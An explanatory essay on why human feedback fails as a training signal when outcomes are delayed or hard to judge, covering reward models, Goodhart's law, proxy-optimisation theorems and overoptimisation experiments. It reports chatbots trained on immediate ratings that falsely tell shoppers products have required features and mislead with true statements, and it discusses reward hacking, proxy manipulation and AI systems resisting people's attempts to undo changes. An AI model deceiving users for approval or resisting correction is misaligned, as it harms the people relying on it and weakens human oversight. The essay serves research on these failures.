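# Limits of human feedback as a training signal when rewards are delayed or hard to specify

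## How human feedback trains a model, and where delay and vagueness enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to continue text. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more reward. Designers traditionally write the reward as a formula, but in RLHF it comes from human opinion.

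Human feedback is a good guide when raters can see what an output is worth, but often they can't, because the results are delayed, the criteria are vague, or both. The value of advice on which degree to take becomes clear only years later, so a rater who scores it today is making a prediction. A rater can finish a short story today, but nobody can list in advance everything that would make it good.

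### Why the method exists

Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave RLHF its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They had in mind tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A reward for scrambling an egg would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how anyone would write one. A simplified function can produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Demonstrations are an alternative, but people cannot demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and a very nonhuman shape. They can still recognise success: someone who cannot define a backflip in joint angles can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. About an hour of such feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

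*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a further weakness of hand-written rewards. A reward given only for success often comes too rarely for a program to learn from, so designers also reward intermediate behaviour. Some of that behaviour merely tends to accompany success, and the program may then pursue it for its own sake.

The method began with tasks that are hard to specify but quick to judge. In the 2017 experiments, raters watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, which showed the behaviour they had to judge, and answered in three to five seconds on average.

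### From comparisons to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to general requests and introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chatbots.

In training, the model first writes several replies to a prompt, and a rater ranks them by preference. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine replies at a time. Ranking four replies yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

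The trainers then fit a *reward model*, a second network that gives each output a score. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of pairwise contests into scores. For a prompt x and two replies A and B, with r as the score:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)]

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The trainers adjust r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). They need this second network because a program in training produces far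 more behaviour than people could score by hand.

Finally the trainers adjust the original model, now called the *policy* (a rule for choosing outputs), to earn high scores. The reward for a reply y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

π is the probability that the policy gives to the reply, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the policy has made a reply ten times as likely as it used to be, the penalty is 2.3β. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Without such a penalty, language models often end up writing nonsense that scores well. This is a case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without giving people more of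 what they wanted.

The recipe worked, in that raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers have since changed parts of it. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes as a standard alternative for models with public weights, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. In *Constitutional AI*, the model criticises and revises its own outputs against written principles, which reduces human labelling. With both methods, a person or a model still evaluates the text before anyone has used it.

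### What the rater can see

In Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT setup, each episode ends after one prompt, one reply and one score. The rater reads the reply without knowing what will result from it. The rater is also not the person who wrote the prompt, and the team acknowledged that a rater might misread what the user wanted.

Early in the project, the researchers asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text, and replaced it with narrower questions that a rater can answer from the text alone, such as whether the reply contains violent content. The new questions were sensible as measurement, but the harm they had first asked about is what mattered, and the new questions capture it only when the text shows signs of it.

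*Foresight feedback* is a rating given before the outcome is known, so it rests on the rater's prediction. *Hindsight feedback* is a rating given after the rater has seen a real or simulated outcome. The difference may be most of what matters for advice on a degree, but it hardly matters for summaries. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who reads only the summary, and a rater who has the post and the summary can check that immediately.

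*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) argues that reward models learn what people approve of, which may not be what benefits them. The *true value* of an output is what the people concerned want from it, measurable or not, and the *proxy reward* is the score that training raises in its place. The paper divides the flaws of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would require another method. It classes raters' lack of information as tractable. In one of its examples, a robot hand learned to move between the camera and an object because this looked like grasping in a flat image. A second camera would presumably have exposed the trick. Delay also deprives raters of information, but no camera can supply it, so delay looks less tractable than the robot hand's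 problem.

### One late result for many choices

If the trainers wait for the outcome, they have one number and a long record of decisions, and they must work out which decisions led to that number. This is the *credit assignment* problem, which Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described in 1961. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) explain that delay makes this problem hard because late feedback carries little information about causes, so a lucky result looks much like a skilful one.

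The problem was small for early chatbots. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts their typical reply at about 500 tokens (pieces of words), with one score for the whole reply. Developers then began to train models with *verifiable rewards*, which are computed by a fixed check, such as comparing the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer. A solution to a hard competition problem can exceed 30,000 tokens, and the only reward is "correct" or "incorrect" at the end. Models that act as agents, browsing the web or editing software, go through 10 to 100 or more rounds of action and response before a task succeeds or fails. Common training methods spread the final reward evenly over everything the model wrote, so if a wrong step in round three ruins the task, dozens of sound later steps receive the same penalty.

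Zhang collected 69 papers on the problem from January 2024 to July 2026, but *From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026) still describes turning sparse final outcomes into reliable credit for intermediate actions as a central challenge. Much of this work concerns maths, code and web tasks, which a computer can often run again from the start. Nobody can rerun a student's first year at university with different advice, so if the student drops out, it may be hard to tell whether the cause was bad advice or something else, such as illness.

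Zhang gives a short proof that a written record may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. In the proof, a hidden circumstance determines, like a coin toss, which of two actions an agent takes, and every recorded outcome is a success. The record doesn't show what would have happened had the agent taken the other action. It is therefore consistent with the first action either improving or worsening the average result, and no amount of such data can settle which is true.

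### A thousand updates, six months each

Even with perfect credit assignment, delayed outcomes would slow training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the basic training loop as running the current policy, adding up the rewards it earned, adjusting it, and then running the adjusted version. If each round had to wait six months for an outcome, 1,000 rounds would take 500 years, compared with about six weeks if raters returned each batch of scores within an hour.

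Running more copies of the model does not shorten the wait between updates. A million copies could advise a million people at once, which would give each update more evidence, so perhaps fewer updates would be needed. But 20 updates would still take ten years, because each round has to test the policy produced by the previous one, and that policy does not exist until the previous round's outcomes are in.

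Trainers could avoid waiting by updating the model every day on whatever outcomes have just arrived, but each outcome would then reflect the policy from about 180 updates earlier. Old company records, such as last year's advice and what happened to the customers, have the same problem. Researchers call such data *off-policy* because the actions came from a policy other than the current one. Sometimes no other data is available. A program that recommends treatments, for example, may have to learn from what doctors did in the past because trial and error on patients would be too dangerous.

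Old records become less useful as the policy changes, because it writes replies they do not contain, and the outcomes of those replies have to be extrapolated. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes a loss of performance in DPO-style training to this mismatch, since the policy trains on another model's outputs but must then produce its own. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to have the updated model write new replies and collect fresh labels on them. Casper and colleagues recommend the same for reward models, which tend to be least accurate on the kinds of outputs the policy is moving toward. When a label takes six months, however, collecting fresh ones means waiting another six months.

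In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), training the small model Phi-2 on its own fresh outputs made it worse, while training it on data from a more distant source made it better. The variety and quality of data can evidently matter more than its freshness. Old logs are therefore useful, particularly when the new policy stays close to the old one, but they contain no information about advice that nobody has given yet.

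### Hard to specify, or hard to judge

In August 2024 Willison (2024), a programmer who keeps a widely read weblog, posted a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the reward model "just a vibe check" and asked how anyone would give an objective reward for telling a joke. Training on verifiable rewards has since transformed performance in maths and programming. It leaves the question about jokes where it was. (One answer is the *rubric reward*, for which a judge, usually a language model, applies a list of written criteria.)

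"Hard to specify" covers two different situations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Crisp* tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have clear criteria and answers that experts agree on. *Fuzzy* tasks lack clear criteria, and competent people may disagree about them. The paper's example of an easy fuzzy task is saying whether a picture contains a bus, which almost everyone gets right even though nobody can write down the rule in terms of pixels. Christiano and colleagues designed RLHF for this kind of task, where the lack of a definition does no harm.

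Disagreement among raters does some harm. The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Casper and colleagues object that current methods treat such differences as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. They also show how comparisons can teach a reward model to undervalue good outputs. Suppose one kind of output is worth 1 and raters always recognize its value. Another kind is worth 10, but raters recognize this only 40% of the time and otherwise give it 0. The second kind loses 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to rank it lower.

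*Hard-to-supervise* tasks are worse because human judgement of them is systematically wrong. More raters will average out random errors, but neither larger samples nor better instructions will correct a blind spot the raters share. The reward model will reproduce that blind spot, and the policy will learn to produce outputs that appeal to it. Casper and colleagues therefore class the problem as fundamental when people cannot evaluate a difficult task or when an output can mislead them. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

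Time often corrects wrong judgements. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiment and a better theory made them give it up. Bowkis and colleagues use this history to argue that science copes with poor individual judgement because later results expose mistakes. Waiting can therefore help people judge a task well that they would otherwise misjudge, though it takes the years worked out above. It doesn't help when the result would come too late to be useful. For example, nobody can safely find out whether a powerful AI system is dangerous by releasing it and watching.

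The table sorts eight kinds of task by when their value shows and how well people can judge it, with maths and fully tested code included for comparison. The columns describe the best verdict available once the value shows. In the bottom row, they describe the verdict people must give without seeing that value. The placements are rough. Research ideas are under "recognition" because experts can read the finished study, though they may misjudge the proposal alone. Chatbots and social feeds are under "wrongly" because users may never trace a change in their mood or opinions back to what they read.

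| When the value shows | Judged by rule | Judged by recognition | Judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Maths with known answers; fully tested code | Fiction | Answers and software that reviewers cannot fully check |
| Later | Forecasts | Shopping and course advice; plans that an overseer approves in advance; research ideas | Chatbot replies and social feeds |
| Never in time to use | – | – | Assessments of AI safety |

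## Why rewarding part of a value can reduce the rest

For most of the tasks in the table above, trainers can measure part of an output's value immediately and the rest late or never. Rewarding the part they can measure sometimes works, but economists, and later AI researchers, have worked out conditions under which raising one part lowers the rest by more than the gain. People usually cite this as *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law grew out of a remark about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975.

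### Workers with several duties

Economists used to treat pay as a compromise between effort and risk, because a bonus for output makes people work harder but also makes their income depend on luck. On this view, an employer who can measure output well should usually tie pay to it, so the large number of fixed-wage contracts was puzzling. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offered an explanation based on workers with more than one duty.

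Suppose a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers now earn more for an hour of test practice than for an hour spent making pupils curious, so they shift time to test practice. The stronger the bonus, the more time they shift. If curiosity matters enough, the school does best to pay a flat salary, even though it can measure test scores accurately and teachers respond strongly to money. This argument assumes that the duties compete for the same time or attention. It also assumes that teachers will do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, since otherwise a flat salary would achieve nothing.

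RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model is roughly comparable to the flat salary. A large penalty weakens the reward's influence and preserves whatever good habits the model already had. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers routinely can't specify a perfect reward, so they should plan for one that differs from what people want, just as the parties to a contract plan for cases it doesn't cover. Those parties sometimes deliberately leave gaps for a court to fill later, when it will know more. This raises the question of whether delaying an AI's release would give designers time to learn what the reward should have contained.

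### Leaving an attribute out of the reward

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a related result about machines. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the reward. A robot then changes the world step by step until it has maximized this proxy reward. More of any attribute is always better, but it always requires more resources, which are limited. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

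If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could reduce that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute and thereby raise the proxy, so it would not have settled yet.

Their main theorem concerns how large this loss can be. For any level of value u, consider the set of feasible states worth at least u. The theorem requires this set to be *compact*, which roughly means that going too far in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or worth less than u. If this holds for every u, then the final value falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes the person put in the reward, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete rewards don't lead to this loss.

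Suppose the true value is ln(a) + ln(b), where a and b are two attributes whose sum cannot exceed 10. The reward omits b, so the proxy is ln(a).

| a | b | Proxy: ln(a) | True value: ln(a) + ln(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

At first the budget has four units to spare, so a can grow without reducing b. After that, every unit added to a must be taken from b. Increasing a adds value at a rate of 1/a, and reducing b removes it at a rate of 1/b, so the trade loses value whenever a is greater than b. At a = 8, value is gained at a rate of 0.125 and lost at a rate of 0.5. Raising a from 9.9 to 9.99 adds less than 0.01 to the proxy and lowers the true value by 2.3. Someone who watched only the proxy would see it rise more slowly but would not see the true value falling.

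Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The researchers tried rewarding each of the six possible pairs of these goals. Each time, the true value eventually fell below its starting level.

### Which assumptions do the work

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that partial rewards can do harm but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation. One of his objections is that the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough. Suppose that b in the example cannot fall below 1. The robot then stops at a = 9 and b = 1, where the value is 2.20, which is worse than the best possible 3.22 but better than the 1.61 at the start. A hard minimum for an unrewarded attribute can therefore prevent much of the damage, if someone can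 measure the attribute well enough to enforce the minimum.

Compactness also excludes cases where a partial reward clearly does harm. Compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we measure the example's value as ab/(1 + ab), which ranks all states in the same order as before but never drops below 0. The theorem no longer applies, even though the robot does exactly what it did before and people regret it just as much.

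Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best feasible states all keep some omitted attribute above its minimum. In that case, the robot will not reach them. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The robot then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

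Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting point. With the floor for b at 1, it fails for people who start at a = 1 and b = 5, because the robot leaves them better off. It holds for people who start at a = 5 and b = 5, because no state with b = 1 is worth more than 2.20. Partial rewards are therefore more dangerous when things are already going well. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar idea in its definition of catastrophe. It compares an AI agent's results with what would have happened without the agent, and a result is catastrophic because the agent undoes benefits people had already achieved.

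A partial reward can also be harmless when the omitted attribute should be given up anyway. In one of Neth's examples, the value is x + 2y, the reward is y, and x and y take the same resources to produce. The robot can trade each unit of x for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximizing y also maximizes the true value. The loss can also be avoided when attributes don't compete. The model assumes that more of any attribute always takes more resources, but clear writing, for instance, can make an argument easier to get right. If an omitted attribute helps the robot achieve a rewarded one, the robot has a reason to preserve it.

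All these results describe where the robot ends up but, as Neth points out, not how fast it gets there. People may stop it long before the end, or other forces may keep it from controlling everything that matters.

### Measuring the rise and fall

A reward model imitates raters' choices, more accurately for some outputs than for others, rather than scoring a list of attributes with some left out, so only experiments can show whether the same rise and fall occurs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the team used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy while also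 tracking the gold score.

They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes n answers and the trainers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they change the policy itself. They measured the distance from the starting model by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of the log ratio in the RLHF penalty. With d as the square root of this distance, the gold score R followed these curves:

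Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − γd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − γ log d)

Here α represents the early gain and γ the later damage, and both differ by method. (The paper uses β for γ.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2γ), halfway to the point where the gain is gone. The reinforcement learning curve peaks about 37% of the way to that point. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit at n = 60,000.

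Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score the policy reached at a given distance, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings.

To interpret the curves, Gao and colleagues used four variants of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had described in 2018:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is the true value plus noise, so choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky noise. If value and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, each extra point of proxy brings half a point of value. That is disappointing, but the value still rises.
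- *Extremal*: the policy moves to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, where scores no longer track value. Longer answers may have been better in the training data, for example, but the reward model may go on favouring length far beyond that range. The team thought this was the main reason for the fall.
- *Causal*: a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
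- *Adversarial*: the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The team considered the models of 2022 too weak for this and warned that their curves might break down once models could do it.

Whether the value stalls or falls also depends on how often the proxy makes huge errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Errors have a *heavy tail* if very large ones are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The highest scores are then mostly due to error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form. If value and error both follow bell curves and value varies more, the value keeps rising under optimisation, even though scores eventually give almost no information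 about which of the top outputs is better. They also construct a case where large errors go together with low value, so optimisation drives the value to its minimum. A lighter tail makes this fall faster, so light tails do not guarantee safety, and trainers rarely know which case they are in.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the rise and fall, but the exact formulas are less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Both that curve and a simple quadratic in d fitted well.

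Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gold score grows roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the rule held exactly, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion, though this is only a rough guide because the fitted curves include an offset. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M fitted far worse. They also prove, for a simplified model, that no method using the same comparisons can beat the √log M rate. This implies that trainers should let the policy's distance from its starting point grow only in proportion to log M.

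All three studies used a model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want. It also leaves out delay, because the gold model scores a finished text immediately. The curves therefore show what happens when a reward model imperfectly copies a judge whose scores are correct by definition. These experiments don't measure the additional error that arises when a judge has to guess at results months away.

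### "Get what we can measure"

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on RLHF, applied the worry to society as a whole in *What failure looks like* (2019). Part I of the post describes a slow failure in which machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure". Christiano thought a sudden takeover by a malicious machine was an unlikely form for an AI catastrophe to take. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, restates the Part I argument in steps. People already find it easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and machine learning widens the difference. Companies and governments therefore give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as a lower rate of reported crime, and leave more and more decisions to them. Eventually the stand-ins diverge from the real goals, and by then people can no longer take the decisions back.

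Rapid progress on tasks with verifiable rewards fits the claim that machine learning favours measurable goals. RLHF is evidence against that claim, since raters can also reward qualities they recognise but cannot measure. Neth's conditions support the claim that proxies eventually diverge from the values they represent. The theorems do not show that people would be unable to stop optimising a proxy, and critics focus on this gap.

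*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* gives a historical example of an incomplete objective. George Dantzig, who invented a method for optimising under constraints in the late 1940s, had a computer work out the best diet for him. The answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. So people can notice that an objective has left something out, and they can correct it or ignore the result. But Dantzig could see these errors just by reading the menu. If the computer had produced a plausible menu that lacked one vitamin, he might have followed it for months without noticing the problem.

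Rohin Shah, who writes a newsletter on AI alignment, also objected to Clarke's argument, saying that a measurable goal may still be better than what it replaces. For instance, a biased police algorithm that reduces crime and costs may be preferable to biased officers who reduce neither. Shah also considers machine learning systems easier to inspect than people, so replacing staff with them one by one need not make an institution more opaque. Clarke accepted the first point but added that an algorithm that is better today may become entrenched and do more harm later.

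Clarke lists five reasons why people might fail to turn back: competition, lobbying by those who profit, real doubt about whether things are getting worse, dependence on the systems, and resistance from the systems. The worked example helps explain the doubt, since any clear measure can become a reward and so the clear measures would all be rising. Shah puts more weight on dependence and resistance. Christiano similarly said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world, AI systems included, would oppose it. This part of the argument is a forecast about politics and future AI, and the evidence on reward models does little to settle it.

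Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more formal case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They note that most known reward hacking has been benign and that designers could usually fix the objective. They then prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective tends to produce catastrophe, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also yields good results. In the worked example, this would mean a robot that can't push *a* much beyond 5.

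People could also change the reward as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot that wastes nothing improves matters, at least for a while, if people reward the attributes that matter most at the moment and update their choice often enough. If the robot can also hold all unrewarded attributes constant, a suitable series of rewards leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all the attributes this well would hardly need a proxy. He prefers to raise the proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether the true value is rising or falling.

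As Neth points out, that sense may come late, and a decline may have some other cause. Suppose that a in the worked example has reached 5 and grows by half a unit a month, and that people learn the true value six months late. The value falls from 3.22 to 3.21 in the first month. People learn of this in the seventh month, when a is 8.5 and the value has fallen to 2.55. If the delay were nine months, they would learn of the first drop just as b reached zero.

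## Shopping and course advice rated before and after the outcome

The reward model experiments above used a judge that was right by definition. A shopper who rates a sales chatbot at the end of a chat is a much weaker judge, because she has not yet used the product and knows little about it beyond what the chatbot told her. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when trainers reward a chatbot for such ratings. It also tested a fix, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before rating the chat.

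### How advice can raise expectations without raising value

The *foresight value* of a conversation is the benefit users expect from it, given their beliefs when it ends. Its *hindsight value* is the benefit to users expected by a forecaster whose beliefs the conversation has not affected. Let s be the state of the world, z the user's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) the average benefit to a user who acts on z in s.

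Foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the forecaster's beliefs

The state of mind z appears in both lines because it determines what the user does next. In the first line it also determines the user's beliefs, so a chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable set is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. She thinks a particular set has a 30% chance of having 8K, so buying it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and she would rather leave. The chatbot then assures her that the set has 8K. She now puts the chance at 90%, so buying seems to be worth 0.8, and she buys the set. The foresight value has risen from 0 to 0.8. If the chance was really 30%, the hindsight value has fallen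 from 0 to −0.4. If the set had been certain to have 8K, the same assurance would have raised both values, and she would have given the chatbot the same rating as she left.

A more accurate reward model would not help here, because even one that predicted this shopper's ratings perfectly would reward the chatbot for making her too hopeful.

Liang and colleagues prove that the more periods of outcomes a rater sees, the closer their comparison of two chatbots comes to the truth. If each period's benefits count for γ times as much as the previous period's, and the rater sees N periods ahead, the benefits they don't see can shift the comparison by at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.9 per month, this limit is 48% after six months and 7% after two years. The proof covers hindsight that stops too early, but not a simulator that gets the outcome wrong.

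### Three televisions and a chatbot

Each scenario in the main experiment has a customer and three products of one type, such as televisions or laptops. Each product has a price and eight features, and the chatbot has a product list that may leave some features unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about their one absolute requirement. In some scenarios the customer also wants the cheapest suitable product.

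A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. The team used 10,000 of these choices to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. In the ordinary version, the simulated customer judged the conversations as soon as they ended. With *partial hindsight*, the customer first made a decision and learned part of the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, the customer had full information about the outcome.

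The researchers scored the customer's true utility as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement
- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $1,860 for a television when a suitable one costs $1,438 therefore scores 0.77.

In one scenario, the customer needed 8K resolution and none of the three televisions had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that options A and C did. Buying either would score −1. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that no option had 8K, which would let the customer leave without buying and score 0, the best available score.

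Another scenario shows why false claims earn good ratings. A customer wanted 8K resolution and a low price. Options A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) had 8K, but the list did not give the resolution of option B ($1,010). The chatbot trained on immediate feedback correctly stated that A and C had 8K, but then recommended B as the cheapest 8K set. This advice appeared to satisfy both wishes, and the customer bought B. The other chatbot recommended C, which scores 1.

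During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction ratings rose while true utility fell. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B, trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, with ratings rescaled to between −1 and 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
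| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something that failed their requirement and would have done better to buy nothing. Training the same model with DPO did less harm (−0.51). With Llama-3-8B, the team found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and online course advice.

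Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used the same trained models to test whether training had confused the chatbots about the products. They looked at the cheapest product in each scenario and varied what the product list showed about the feature the customer had asked for. When the list left the feature unspecified, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the list showed that the product lacked it, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

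The researchers also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and used the probability of its answer to measure its belief. These beliefs changed much less than the claims did. The "Bullshit Index", which is one minus the strength of the correlation between belief and claim, rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure of belief is crude, but the result suggests that the model still had the information it needed to give honest advice. Training had weakened the link between that information and what the model told customers.

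Some of the damage came from *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After adjusting for other kinds of misleading language, true utility was 0.49 lower in conversations with paltering than in those without it before training, and 0.89 lower after training. Checking each sentence for accuracy would therefore miss part of the problem.

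Both kinds of training used only shopping scenarios, but their effects extended beyond shopping. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a public set of trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after hindsight training.

### What 200 people said before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

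| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

With about 100 people per chatbot, a difference of 0.05 in the first rating could easily be due to chance. A company that collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The first rating correlated with how well the purchase turned out for the honest chatbot, because customers who had heard the truth could judge the advice reasonably well, but not for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

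This is good evidence that people are misled by the same claims as the simulated customers, but weaker evidence about how people feel after a real purchase. The participants spent about five minutes on the task, had not chosen the requirement themselves and paid nothing for the television. The ten scenarios were all about shopping. Participants also gave the second rating right after seeing a message about the requirement. Because the requirement largely determines the utility score, the agreement between the rating and the score is unsurprising.

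### When an imperfect simulator is good enough

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation works even if the simulator makes mistakes. If its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot writes, describing a product falsely cannot improve the outcome that the rater sees, so training does not reward false descriptions. Their test with a weaker simulator supports this. The chatbot's own 7B model simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70B model, but true utility still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

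Even so, training can exploit mistakes that the simulator would make anyway. Suppose that course A is worth 0.5 to a student and course B is worth 0.3, but the simulator predicts 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. A chatbot trained on these predictions will recommend B, and it can do so without saying anything false. With thousands of courses, training would favour the ones that the simulator overrates most, which is another example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Such errors were unlikely in the television experiment, because the product list shows whether a set has 8K.

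Keeping the simulator independent of the chatbot is also harder outside shopping. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. That works if a customer decides to buy option B, because the simulator can look it up in the product list. But if a student decides to follow a ten-step study plan written by the chatbot, the simulator has to read the plan, and training could reward the chatbot for writing plans that sound more promising than they are.

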